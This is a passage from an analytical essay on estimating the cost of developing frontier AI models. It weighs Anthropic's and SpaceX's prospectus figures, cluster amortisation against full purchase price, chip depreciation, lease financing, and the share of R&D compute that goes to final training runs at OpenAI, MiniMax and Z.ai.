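| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
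| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

Anthropic's total is between $7.3 billion and $7.4 billion for 2025, and $14 billion for the twelve months to June 2026. A model developed over the later period would therefore appear to cost almost twice as much as one developed over 2025, even if each took the same share of the company's computing.

The computing line combines R&D with inference. Sacra points out that it includes spending beyond serving customers, so comparing it with revenue doesn't give the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. An outsider has to use the leaked information to separate the two.

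Epoch AI's figure of $4.1 billion for Anthropic's training in 2025 comes directly from The Information's article of December 2025. Its figure of $2.7 billion for inference is 60% of revenue, inferred from a reported gross margin of 40%. That probably overstates inference a little, because the direct costs of a service usually also include customer support and payment fees. But some companies record the computing for free users as a marketing expense, which would exclude it from this estimate. Epoch AI calls its figures for Anthropic "somewhat speculative".

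The two uses add up to $6.8 billion, about 8% less than the $7.3 billion to $7.4 billion in the accounts, which is close for a leak from before the end of the year. The difference of roughly half a billion dollars might be spending late in the year or infrastructure left out of the leak's training figure. If it was all R&D, Anthropic spent nearer $4.7 billion than $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025.

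The two figures for total expenses differ more than the compute figures do. Epoch AI gets $9.7 billion by adding projected revenue of $4.5 billion to a projected loss of $5.2 billion. Parekh quotes a loss of $7.7 billion for 2025, apparently after removing the revaluation of Anthropic's convertible notes. With revenue of $4.6 billion, that implies expenses of $12.3 billion. Much of the difference may come from how the loss is defined. The projected loss was EBITDA, which excludes interest, tax and the depreciation of equipment, and many companies also exclude pay in shares from the version they show investors. The $7.7 billion may also include other changes in the value of financial instruments, since such charges made up most of the comparable loss in the first half of 2026. Neither total is a good basis for estimating a model's cost. The compute figures are more useful because they are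 nearly the same in the leak and the accounts.

Inference can't have taken 60% of revenue in the first half of 2026, as it did in 2025, because it would then have cost $9.8 billion, more than the $8.945 billion Anthropic spent on all compute and infrastructure. Gross margin must have risen, but it's unclear by how much. Dividing the $8.945 billion between R&D and inference in the same proportions as in 2025 gives $5.4 billion for R&D and implies a gross margin of about 78%. If the margin was 60%, R&D compute was only $2.4 billion. Without a better figure for inference, the R&D total for those six months is uncertain by more than a factor of two, even before it is divided among models.

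Anthropic's computing bill rose by more than 75% from the second quarter to the third, reaching $9.9 billion. Of that, $5.0 billion went on capacity under short-term contracts, which the company describes as significantly more expensive than its multi-year deals. If short-term capacity costs 50% more (an invented figure), the same computing would have cost $8.2 billion under long contracts. A jump in spending can therefore overstate the growth in chip-hours, because accounts, like rental estimates, reflect the price the company paid.

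A company's annual spending on computing can be far higher than the cost of training one of its models. Dario Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train. According to You, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, the year before the model came out. The model's training cost was roughly a tenth of that, and a smaller share of 2024 spending, which was surely higher. Attributing a whole year's computing to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would therefore overestimate its training cost at least several times over.

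### Losses, commitments and cash in the bank

The most striking numbers in the prospectus, such as Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, are among the least useful for estimating investment in a model. The company's operating expenses in that period were $17.0 billion, and its operating loss was $693 million. Adding the net loss to the $16.3 billion of revenue would wrongly suggest that it spent $97 billion.

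Most of the difference comes from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. If the shares a company owes rise in value from $1 billion to $3 billion, the company records a $2 billion loss without spending any money. EconoTimes reports that these revaluations accounted for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss, and Parekh attributes another $8.8 billion to related agreements. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for that quarter, again mostly from the rising value of the notes. These losses grow when investors value Anthropic more highly, so they can be largest when the business is doing well, and they are unrelated to what Claude cost to train.

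Commitments are a different problem, because Anthropic has promised to pay them. Totals from the October filing range from $542 billion (Forlini) to about $800 billion (Parekh and Mowshowitz). The amended filing a week later gave $895.4 billion. Some of the increase was new business, including a rise in the commitment to Google's cloud service from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. The remaining differences probably depend on whether the total includes leases that haven't started and contracts signed after the accounts closed.

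Only the nearest payments are much use for estimating what current models cost. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, about half of the total is due before 2031, and nearly all the rest is due between then and 2045. Even the $69.8 billion is 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate, so it is a better guide to how fast the company expects to grow than to what its current models cost.

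Anthropic has agreed to pay $125.2 billion over five years, before interest, to lease equipment in data centres that its partners will run, according to Forlini. Under US accounting rules, some leases of this kind appear as depreciation and interest instead of rent. Depending on how Anthropic presents these leases, part of its computing spending could also move out of the compute line that outsiders now use.

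Anthropic has not spent most of the money it has raised. According to Parekh, the company has raised $141.1 billion since it began, of which $131.7 billion was still in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Treating the full $141.1 billion as spending would overstate spending many times over. More than three-quarters of the funding arrived in the first half of 2026, too late to pay for any model released before that year.

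Subtracting Anthropic's cash from the money it has raised understates its spending. The difference is $9.4 billion, which is the basis for Mowshowitz's remark that Anthropic "has spent very little money". But compute and infrastructure alone cost about $16 billion between January 2025 and June 2026, and customers' payments covered much of that. A small error in either figure also changes the result a lot, because both are much larger than the difference between them. With the $122 billion of cash that Tully gives, the difference doubles to $19 billion.

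A funding round can be much larger than what a company spends on its models, but it is a tempting proxy because companies publicize funding rounds more than their computing bills. In late May 2026, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion, more than eleven times its spending that quarter on computing for all the models it was training, testing or running for customers.

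## Should a model be charged for the whole cluster or for the months it used?

The $800 million and $500 million estimates for GPT-4 include the cost of an entire cluster, while the $40 million and $63 million estimates include only about three months of its use. Both sides roughly agree on how many chips OpenAI used and for how long, so the dispute is over whether GPT-4's cost should include the rest of the chips' lives.

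### The mortgage argument

The case for charging a model for the whole cluster is based on rental prices. Renting the chips for GPT-4's final run costs about $60 million only if each chip costs around $1 an hour, and the analyst argues that such prices require commitments of several years, which cover most of the hardware's useful life. By the end of such a contract, the chips are old and the customer has already paid for them, whereas an ordinary rental leaves the owner with something worth about as much as before. The analyst therefore thinks these contracts are more like mortgages than rentals, and that a developer must be able to fund the whole cluster even if it needs the chips for only three months.

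Simple arithmetic mostly supports the comparison. A chip rented out constantly at $1 an hour earns $8,760 a year. An A100 with its share of the server and network cost about $30,600 based on Cottier and colleagues' inputs, or about $21,400 based on the analyst's own hardware check.

| Length of contract at $1 an hour | Total rent per chip | Share of $30,600 | Share of $21,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 days | $2,280 | 7% | 11% |
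| 1 year | $8,760 | 29% | 41% |
| 3 years | $26,280 | 86% | 123% |
| 4 years | $35,040 | 115% | 164% |

A customer who rents for four years covers the purchase price of the hardware on either estimate. Electricity takes only about $1,700 of the four-year rent, but the provider also has to pay for the building, staff and interest, so it would do little better than break even if each chip cost $30,600. If each chip cost $21,400, the provider would recover the purchase price in about two and a half years, and the remaining rent would be mostly profit.

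The claim that low prices require long commitments is the weaker step. Cottier and colleagues concluded from a few custom quotes that developers would pay close to the three-year price even on shorter contracts. If that is right, a developer could have paid about $1 an hour without committing for most of the hardware's life. But a few quotes aren't much evidence, and the largest developers mostly sign for four or five years.

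Even a four-year contract for a cluster doesn't mean the first model trained on it should bear the whole cost, just as a taxi company that borrows the full price of a car doesn't charge that amount to its first passenger.

### Later models use the same chips

Cottier and colleagues amortise the cost of hardware because it normally remains available after a training run finishes. If GPT-4's cluster, which cost about $770 million based on their inputs, did consecutive 95-day runs for four years, it would train 15 models. Charging each model for the whole cluster would give a total of $11.6 billion for $770 million of equipment.

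If the owner spreads the purchase price evenly over the hardware's life, the gap between the two ways of charging has a simple form:

purchase price ÷ amortised cost = useful life ÷ length of the run

If hardware lasts four years, buying it costs about 15 times as much as the amortised charge for a 95-day run. The ratio falls to 8 if the hardware lasts two years and rises to 23 if it lasts six. It is also higher for shorter runs, and the median training time in Cottier and colleagues' data was about 33 days, which gives a ratio of 44 over four years. These numbers fit their general finding, from 40 estimates, that buying the hardware costs roughly 10 to 100 times as much as the amortised charge.

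GPT-4's estimated cost is $800 million for the whole cluster and $40 million for the months it used, a ratio of 20. The ratio is higher than 15 because, under the depreciation curve used, each chip had lost 43% of its value before training began, and the $40 million excludes that loss.

This is questionable because the curve starts when the chip becomes available, not when the buyer pays for it. Cottier and colleagues' price data put a new A100 at $12,500 in 2022, down from $15,000 in 2020. If Microsoft bought the chips new just before the run, each one cost about $25,500 with its server and network, and was worth that much when training began, not $17,400. GPT-4's hardware cost would then be $52 million instead of $35 million, and the whole cluster would have cost about $640 million. With energy included, the ratio falls from 20 to about 12. The gap is still large, but a good part of the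 published gap may come from an assumption about when Microsoft bought the chips.

The reply to the mortgage argument also depends on the cluster staying busy. If it doesn't, the runs that do happen should arguably share the cost of the idle time. The next table spreads $770 million evenly over all the work the cluster does in a four-year life.

| Use of the cluster over four years | Hardware cost per 95-day run |
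|---|---|
| Busy all the time | $50 million |
| Busy half the time | $100 million |
| One run a year | $193 million |
| One run in total | $770 million |

Charging GPT-4 for the whole cluster is right only if the hardware does nothing useful before or after the run and nobody will buy it. A developer that bought a cluster for one model and then went bankrupt in a market full of unwanted chips would come close to meeting those conditions.

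### How fast do AI chips lose value?

Chips wearing out is not the main problem. BLOOM's developers had one or two hardware failures a week while training it on 384 A100s. Cottier and colleagues calculate that even if every failure had destroyed a chip, the average chip would have lasted 3.7 years. Nvidia also repairs or replaces faulty chips under warranty.

Chips can become obsolete long before they break. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that each generation does more computing per watt. Once running an old chip costs more in electricity and cooling than its output can earn, the chip is worth almost nothing, whatever its book value. The H100 is still far from that point. On the assumptions behind GPT-4's energy cost, an H100 uses about 8 cents of electricity an hour, while in March 2026 it rented for $2.35 an hour on a one-year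 contract.

The argument is stronger for a data centre that has no spare power. Its owner might replace H100s that are still profitable, because newer chips would earn more from the same electricity supply. But the old chips would still be worth something to a buyer with spare power.

Princeton CITP suggests using rental prices to test whether old chips are still in demand. For much of 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, most observers expected the H100's rent to drop steeply as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived, and financial analysts criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of GPUs over six years. Rents rose instead, and by spring 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise* puts the H100 at just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and nearly $3 later.

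Resale prices are harder to interpret. Barkr's index of used GPU prices follows the same GPU models over time, so a shift towards newer chips shouldn't affect it. The index rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118.2 in March 2026. Over the same 20 months, Cottier and colleagues' depreciation curve would have cut a chip's value by 42%.

By contrast, Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* describes used H100s selling for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024 and then dropping sharply in price, while new ones stayed between $25,000 and $40,000 into early 2026. This is hard to reconcile with Barkr's index, but the index covers many GPU models, and the $50,000 sales may have been a few desperate purchases that hardly affected the average. Anyone who paid $50,000 for a used H100 probably lost a lot of money on it, even though the market as a whole held up.

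The A100 has been on sale since 2020, so it allows a longer test of the depreciation curve. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, found refurbished A100s with 40 GB of memory for about $7,800 from specialist sellers, and a Reddit comment that put used ones at $2,000 to $4,000. The curve predicts about $2,100 for a chip that cost $15,000 in 2020, which is close to the lowest of these prices but too low for the rest. Laurent warns that these are asking prices for cards in different conditions, and asking prices tend to be higher than what buyers pay.

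Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI chips have been losing value more slowly than the amortised estimates assume. But this is due to a severe shortage, and a glut could quickly reverse the trend.

Very fast depreciation wouldn't justify charging for the whole cluster either. As an extreme case, Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses half its value every year, and their cost estimates rose by only 30% on average. At that rate, a new cluster would lose about 17% of its value during a 95-day run, and the owner could still use or sell the rest.

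### Who pays if the chips sit idle?

The mortgage argument is much better as a point about risk. Somebody, not necessarily the developer, has to pay for the cluster before training starts and will lose money if nobody wants the chips afterwards.

A developer can lease a cluster it doesn't have the cash to buy, as Anthropic is doing. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces part of the money. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up solely to buy Google TPU systems drawing more than a gigawatt of power and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the amount they have lent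 never far exceeds the value of the hardware available to sell.

If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money from the equipment. Broadcom, which profits when developers use more TPUs, has agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. The 2.75-percentage-point difference is a rough price for the risk that Anthropic defaults and the used TPUs sell badly. Epoch AI calls this difference an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

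This deal supports only part of the mortgage argument. Anthropic had to promise payments for most of the hardware's likely life, with the equipment as security, as a house secures a mortgage. But it didn't have to put up the money for the cluster. Whether a developer can train a frontier model therefore depends less on how much cash it has than on whether lenders and suppliers believe it will keep paying.

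Borrowing also adds interest, which the amortised estimates leave out. The two groups of debt with known fixed rates average about 6.2%. Spreading the price of hardware over five years makes the yearly charge 20% of the price, so interest at 6.2% adds nearly a third to that charge at first, and less as Anthropic repays the debt.

### The case of Colossus

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, built its own clusters. Colossus and Colossus II, near Memphis in Tennessee, now belong to SpaceX, which bought xAI and then sold shares to the public in June 2026. xAI got the first part of Colossus running in 122 days by using the shell of an old factory. Together, the two sites had about 1 gigawatt of computing capacity in March 2026, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports 1.4 gigawatts a few months later.

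Reported cluster costs vary widely. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* cites a draft prospectus that put the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, and suggests that SpaceX could recoup its AI infrastructure spending in under a month. The $2.7 million almost certainly excludes chips. The builders of five data centres for Anthropic borrowed $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts, or $10.6 million per megawatt, for the sites and buildings alone. That is close to the industry benchmark, so the benchmark probably excludes chips too.

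Capital spending is a better guide. SpaceX's *S-1 Excerpts*, a set of pages from its original prospectus, gives these figures for its AI business:

| Period | AI capital spending | AI depreciation and amortisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 2024 | $5.6 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 2025 | $12.7 billion | $3.6 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $7.7 billion | $1.5 billion |

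The spending adds up to $26.5 billion, or about $27 million for each megawatt running in March 2026. The clusters could have cost less than this, because the total includes equipment that wasn't yet running and purchases for the social network X. They could also have cost more, because the total may leave out hardware the company leases. The depreciation column is less precise, since it also includes assets other than chips.

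By the end of March 2025, a few months before Grok 4 came out, the AI business had spent about $8.7 billion. That is 18 times the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4, close to the ratio for GPT-4. Charging the full amount to Grok 4 would include equipment that a customer has since started paying for.

That customer is Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, says that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at the two sites, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. The full price comes to $5.27 per chip-hour if the GPUs are available around the clock. The 35 months at full price add up to almost $44 billion, a little above the estimate of about $40 billion by Weinberg and Wayt in *The 7 Biggest Reveals in SpaceX's IPO Filing*.

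Before deducting running costs, 21 months of this rent would equal everything the AI business had spent on equipment and buildings since the start of 2023, even though Anthropic is renting only part of the capacity. Anthropic would therefore have paid the equivalent of the full mortgage well before the contract ended, and SpaceX would still own the equipment and buildings.

But either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice after the first three months, so Anthropic hasn't committed to pay for the full three years. From then on, its firm obligation at any time is about $3.7 billion, less than a tenth of the headline value. This probably explains why SiliconANGLE reports only $14.1 billion in contracted sales from all the cloud agreements SpaceX signed that quarter.

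If Anthropic used all 325,000 GPUs for a 95-day training run, the rent would be $3.9 billion, and it could return the chips soon afterwards. Charging that model for the full $44 billion would make little sense, because Anthropic would never have to pay it.

The price may reflect this flexibility. At $5.27, a chip-hour costs almost twice the market average of $2.82 for an H100. The comparison isn't exact, because the prospectus doesn't specify which GPUs Anthropic gets, and the newer B200 rents for $5.50 to $5.80, according to Digital Citizen. If Anthropic counts the SpaceX contract as short-term, three months of it would account for $3.75 billion of the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term capacity in the third quarter. The high price supports the analyst's premise that cheap chip-hours require long commitments, but it also shows that a developer can avoid the commitment by paying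 more per hour.

SpaceX has therefore kept most of the risk of idle chips. Its original prospectus described the deal as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity", so some of the cluster may have been idle, or about to be, before the deal. SpaceX can also take the capacity back for its own models, so Anthropic risks losing the chips in the middle of a project.

So far, the arrangement has worked well for the owner. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that revenue from the AI business rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third. Anthropic's rent at the full rate would be about half of the third-quarter figure. If Anthropic gave notice, SpaceX would have 90 days to find other work for 325,000 GPUs. After that, SpaceX's shareholders would bear any cost of leaving them idle.

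## How much spending lies outside the final training run?

Charging GPT-4 only for the months it used its cluster settles how to count the hardware, but it doesn't determine which work to include. The $40 million and $63 million estimates leave out staff pay and the experiments before the final run.

### The experiments behind one model

Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a frontier model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run, with a median of 2.2. The extra covers experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They had four pieces of evidence for this multiplier:

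| Evidence | What it covers | Total computing ÷ final run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | The final run and the smaller versions OpenAI described | at least 1.14 |
| Meta's AI infrastructure | One unit of experimentation for every two of training | 1.5 |
| OPT-175B | The developers' own rough estimate of total cost | about 2 |
| BLOOM | 63% of computing went to smaller models | 2.7 |

The GPT-3 ratio leaves out failures and unpublished experiments, so it is a minimum. Meta's ratio counts some retraining and tuning as "training", so it probably understates the work outside the final run. None of the four ratios is close to 4. Cottier and colleagues chose 4 as their upper limit based on a plausible but unmeasured judgement that a developer might need several large experiments before the main run.

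The evidence is also a poor match for GPT-4. OPT was an attempt to replicate GPT-3, so its developers already knew that the basic design worked. OpenAI had no such model to copy, so GPT-4's true multiplier could well be in the upper half of the range.

Multiplying GPT-4's $40 million by 2.2 gives $88 million, close to the $90 million that Cottier and colleagues estimate for hardware over the model's whole development. The full range of multipliers gives $48 million to $160 million. At rental prices, the same calculation raises the computing estimate from $63 million for the final run to $139 million for the whole development, with a range of $76 million to $252 million.

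### Staff, and Sam Altman's figure

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of researchers, engineers and managers. They counted the contributors listed in each model's paper, assumed how much of their time each person gave, and multiplied by typical industry pay. GPT-4's paper lists 284 contributors. At the median assumptions (20% of full time and $330,000 a year in pay and benefits), that is the equivalent of 57 full-time employees costing $19 million a year.

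For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, staff made up 29 to 49% of development cost, hardware 47 to 64%, and energy 2 to 6%. Gemini had the 49% staff share. Google gets its own chips cheaply, which raises the share of every other cost. Gemini's paper also lists 941 contributors, many of whom probably did little work on the model, so the staff estimate may be too high.

Excluding equity substantially lowers the staff share of costs, to 19–33% (21–33% in the paper's main text). The assumed value of this equity ranges from $35,000 to $490,000 per person per year. Cottier and colleagues warn that their pay estimates may be especially unreliable for a company like the early OpenAI, whose equity was hard to value.

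Company accounts show a similar share for staff. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed finances. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of that year. Staff therefore made up 25% of the combined spending at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, although the staff figures may include employees who did no research.

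If hardware was 47 to 64% of GPT-4's development cost, $90 million of hardware implies a total of about $140 million to $190 million. The lower end is more likely, because the 47% figure is probably for Gemini. Sam Altman's statement that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million fits this range but sets no upper limit. The final run alone would have cost more than $100 million if OpenAI paid $2 per chip-hour. Altman's statement is therefore good evidence that OpenAI actually paid more than $40 million, but it doesn't help much in choosing among the higher figures.

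### OpenAI's computing in 2024

Another way to estimate spending outside final runs is to start from a company's total computing bill. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI in 2024, using documents that OpenAI showed investors that September and journalists later saw. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, amortised over "multiple years".

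The $1 billion for research is hard to interpret because OpenAI may have spread its research bill evenly over two years, in which case only half of what it spent in 2024 would appear as a cost that year. Epoch AI assumed it did and doubled the figure to $2 billion, which brings R&D compute spending to $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs of released models made up about 9.6% of that, or $480 million.

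The two-year schedule is a guess. The $1 billion might also include some research spending from 2023, which Epoch AI's calculation leaves out. The third row below assumes that OpenAI spent a third as much on research in 2023 as in 2024, in line with You's finding that its compute spending triples each year.

| How OpenAI recorded research compute | Research spending in 2024 | Total R&D compute | Share for final runs |
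|---|---|---|---|
| All in the year it was spent | $1 billion | $4 billion | 12% |
| Over two years, nothing from 2023 | $2 billion | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Over two years, including some from 2023 | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion | 11% |
| Over three years, nothing from 2023 | $3 billion | $6 billion | 8% |

The total moves by $2 billion, but the share for final runs stays close to a tenth.

OpenAI's audited accounts, which came out later, make a much longer schedule unlikely. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports total R&D expenses of $7.81 billion for 2024, including staff, data and computing. A four-year schedule would put R&D compute at $7 billion and leave only $0.8 billion for everything else, which seems too little for a company that was already giving its researchers large amounts of stock. This assumes that the accounts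 record the cost of research in the year it was done, as US rules generally require. The accounts can't be used to distinguish between the four cases in the table.

### How much did GPT-4.5 cost?

Most of the $480 million is the estimated cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI based the estimate on the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the rental price. The cluster was probably at Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, which Epoch AI studied in satellite images. The run probably lasted from May to September 2024.

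Epoch AI gave each input a low and a high value, with a 10% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 10% chance that it is above the high one. The middle column here is the geometric mean of the two (the square root of low times high), which suits inputs that could be wrong by a similar factor in either direction.

| | Low | Geometric midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
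| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Chip-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.2 billion |

The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If they vary independently, there is about an 80% chance that the cost was between $205 million and $750 million.

This estimate doesn't fit easily with the 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI lists for GPT-4.5. Doing that much computation in 185 million chip-hours would require 61% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, which is very high, or 30% with 8-bit numbers, which is ordinary. Epoch AI preferred the cluster estimate because it had better evidence for the chips and dates than for the FLOP.

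Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's other models from their training FLOP, again as ranges. The range for GPT-4o is 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the range for the video generator Sora Turbo spans a factor of a hundred. For the o-series, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, Epoch AI assumed 1 to 30% of the compute used to train the models they were built on. The geometric midpoints of all these ranges add up to about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which costs $65 million on H100s at 34% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. Adding the cost of GPT-4.5 gives about $460 million, close to Epoch AI's total.

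GPT-4.5 accounts for about four-fifths of OpenAI's spending on final training runs, so the estimate that these runs took 9.6% of R&D compute depends heavily on the cost estimate for that one model. That share would be 6% if GPT-4.5 cost $205 million and 17% if it cost $750 million.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

One company in one year could be an exception, so Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai. The R&D compute figures for these two are much more certain because they come from the companies' prospectuses instead of a leak. The figures for the final runs are still estimates. Most of the models are public, so Denain and Wu could start from known or estimated FLOP and apply the usual chip-hour formula.

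A company pays for a model's development before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with models released one quarter later.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs | Share | R&D compute ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% | 10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
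| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

Utilisation and chip prices are uncertain, so Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation. They drew a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculated the result, and repeated this 50,000 times to show how much the result varies. In each round they applied the same price and utilisation to every model, on the grounds that these depend mostly on the market and the period. This is sensible, and it widens the range of results because errors for different models can't cancel out.

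Denain and Wu give utilisation during reinforcement learning as 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix. The geometric midpoints are 10% and 3.2%, so each FLOP of reinforcement learning costs about three times as much under the second range. If we assume, purely for illustration, that a tenth of a company's final-run FLOP went to reinforcement learning, switching from the first range to the second raises the cost of its final runs by 44%. On that assumption, if the simulation used the main-text range but the appendix is right, MiniMax's 22.6% share for final runs would rise to about 32%. If the simulation used the appendix range but the main text is right, the share would fall to about 16%. Final runs are a minority of spending in both cases.

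MiniMax's spending total is also in doubt. Epoch AI's separate breakdown gives $142 million of R&D compute for the first nine months of 2025, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for those nine months plus the previous quarter. One of them must be wrong unless the two figures rest on different definitions of R&D compute. If the nine-month figure is right, the twelve-month total was more than $142 million and MiniMax's share was below 22.6%.

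The video model Hailuo 02 matters more than either of these. Its final run cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median estimate of $18 million, which is more than half of the $32 million in the table. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to the other two companies. Denain and Wu call that share a lower bound, because they could remove Hailuo's final runs but not the research behind them. I wouldn't draw much from MiniMax's higher share, because it depends so heavily on one uncertain cost estimate.

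Z.ai's share has errors in both directions. The $216 million covers only fees to outside computing providers. Z.ai also owns some hardware, so its full R&D compute was higher and the share for final runs was lower. But spending was also growing extremely fast. About $183 million of the $216 million fell in the first half of 2025, and much of that may have gone to models released after September, which the calculation leaves out. A one-quarter lag works well when spending is steady, but when it is growing this fast, a slightly longer lag could change the share a lot.

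### Why both ranges can be right

The three companies spent 4 to 10 times as much on R&D compute as on final runs, which is above the range of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used. Both results can be right, because Cottier and colleagues estimated the compute behind one model, while Denain and Wu measured all the compute a company used to create models, including unreleased models, basic research and early work on later models.

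For OpenAI, four times $480 million is $1.9 billion, so even the highest multiplier would leave $3.1 billion of the $5 billion for research that led to no released model in the period. The median multiplier of 2.2 would leave $3.9 billion. For MiniMax, four times the cost of its final runs is $127 million, nearly all of the $141 million, which is plausible for a small company with little money to spend on research for its own sake.

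The two ranges also use different units, computing for Cottier and colleagues and dollars for Denain and Wu. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does, because chips wait between jobs and researchers stop to fix errors. Suppose experiments achieve half the utilisation of final runs (an invented ratio). A company that spends 10% of its money on final runs then does 18% of its FLOP in them, and the tenfold ratio in dollars becomes 5.5 in computing. Measuring in dollars therefore raises Denain and Wu's ratio, but they also lower it by counting fine-tuning as part of the final run, whereas Cottier and colleagues put it in the multiplier.

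Even so, the range of 1.2 to 4 may be too low for a frontier model today. The evidence for it dates from 2022 or earlier, when a developer could scale up a known design and expect a better model. Research on reinforcement learning and synthetic data has grown since then, but company totals can't show how much of that research a particular model needed.

### Does shared research belong to any one model?

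The table shows how much this matters for GPT-4.5 by applying different rules to the same $5 billion of R&D compute. The fourth rule divides the spending outside final runs equally among the four models that Epoch AI lists as significant: GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, Sora Turbo and o3, which OpenAI previewed in December 2024.

| Rule | Computing cost of GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| Final run only | $0.4 billion |
| Final run times 2.2 | $0.9 billion |
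| Final run times 4 | $1.6 billion |
| Final run plus a quarter of all other R&D compute | $1.5 billion |
| All R&D compute, in proportion to final runs | $4.1 billion |

The last rule is probably the worst, because the size of a final run is a bad guide to how much research a model needed. It assigns four-fifths of OpenAI's research spending to GPT-4.5, which had by far the largest final run. The o-series had small final runs, but teaching a model to reason was new and must have taken a lot of experimentation. According to SemiAnalysis, post-training and reinforcement learning alone drove OpenAI's improvements for 18 months.

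Even a final run can serve several models. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. If so, pre-training GPT-4o is part of the cost of each model, but OpenAI paid for it only once. Denain and Wu avoid double counting by including a shared base model once in the company's total. This method works for a company's total, but it doesn't give the cost of an individual model such as o3.

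Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, ran into the same problem with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They wanted to compare what it earned with what it cost to develop, but concluded that there was "no conceptually clean way" to assign it a share of OpenAI's R&D spending. Work on o1 and o3 probably helped GPT-5 to reason, and some of the work on GPT-5 will help its successors. It is also unclear whether to include failed experiments that did not change how OpenAI trained GPT-5.

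As an illustration, Sevilla and colleagues attributed to GPT-5 all of OpenAI's R&D spending between the release of o3 in April 2025 and the release of GPT-5 less than four months later. They put this at 35% of the year's R&D, or about $5 billion. The 35% looks too high, because those 113 days are 31% of the year and fall mostly in its first half, when spending was lower. With the 2.3-fold annual growth they assume, the share is about 29%, or $4.3 billion. That is still more than the roughly $2 billion in gross profit OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its main model, so their conclusion still holds.

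Renting chips for GPT-5's recorded FLOP would cost about $100 million at $2 per chip-hour. In their illustration, Sevilla and colleagues assign the model $5 billion, more than forty times as much. They don't present this figure as the cost of GPT-5, but readers could easily quote it that way.

A useful test is to ask what the company would have saved by not making the model. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI would have saved the final run and the trial runs that prepared for it, but would still have done most of its work on reasoning and video. A model's development cost therefore includes the experiments aimed at it but not general research, which is a cost of the company. Outsiders can't easily apply this test because they don't know what each experiment was for. The test also leaves a large amount of spending that isn't assigned to any model, so a company could make money on every model by this measure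 and still lose money overall.

Most of these difficulties don't apply to BLOOM, because its developers ran one project with one main model. The more models a company makes from the same research, the less meaningful it is to give a development cost for any one of them.

### Figures for 2025 and 2026

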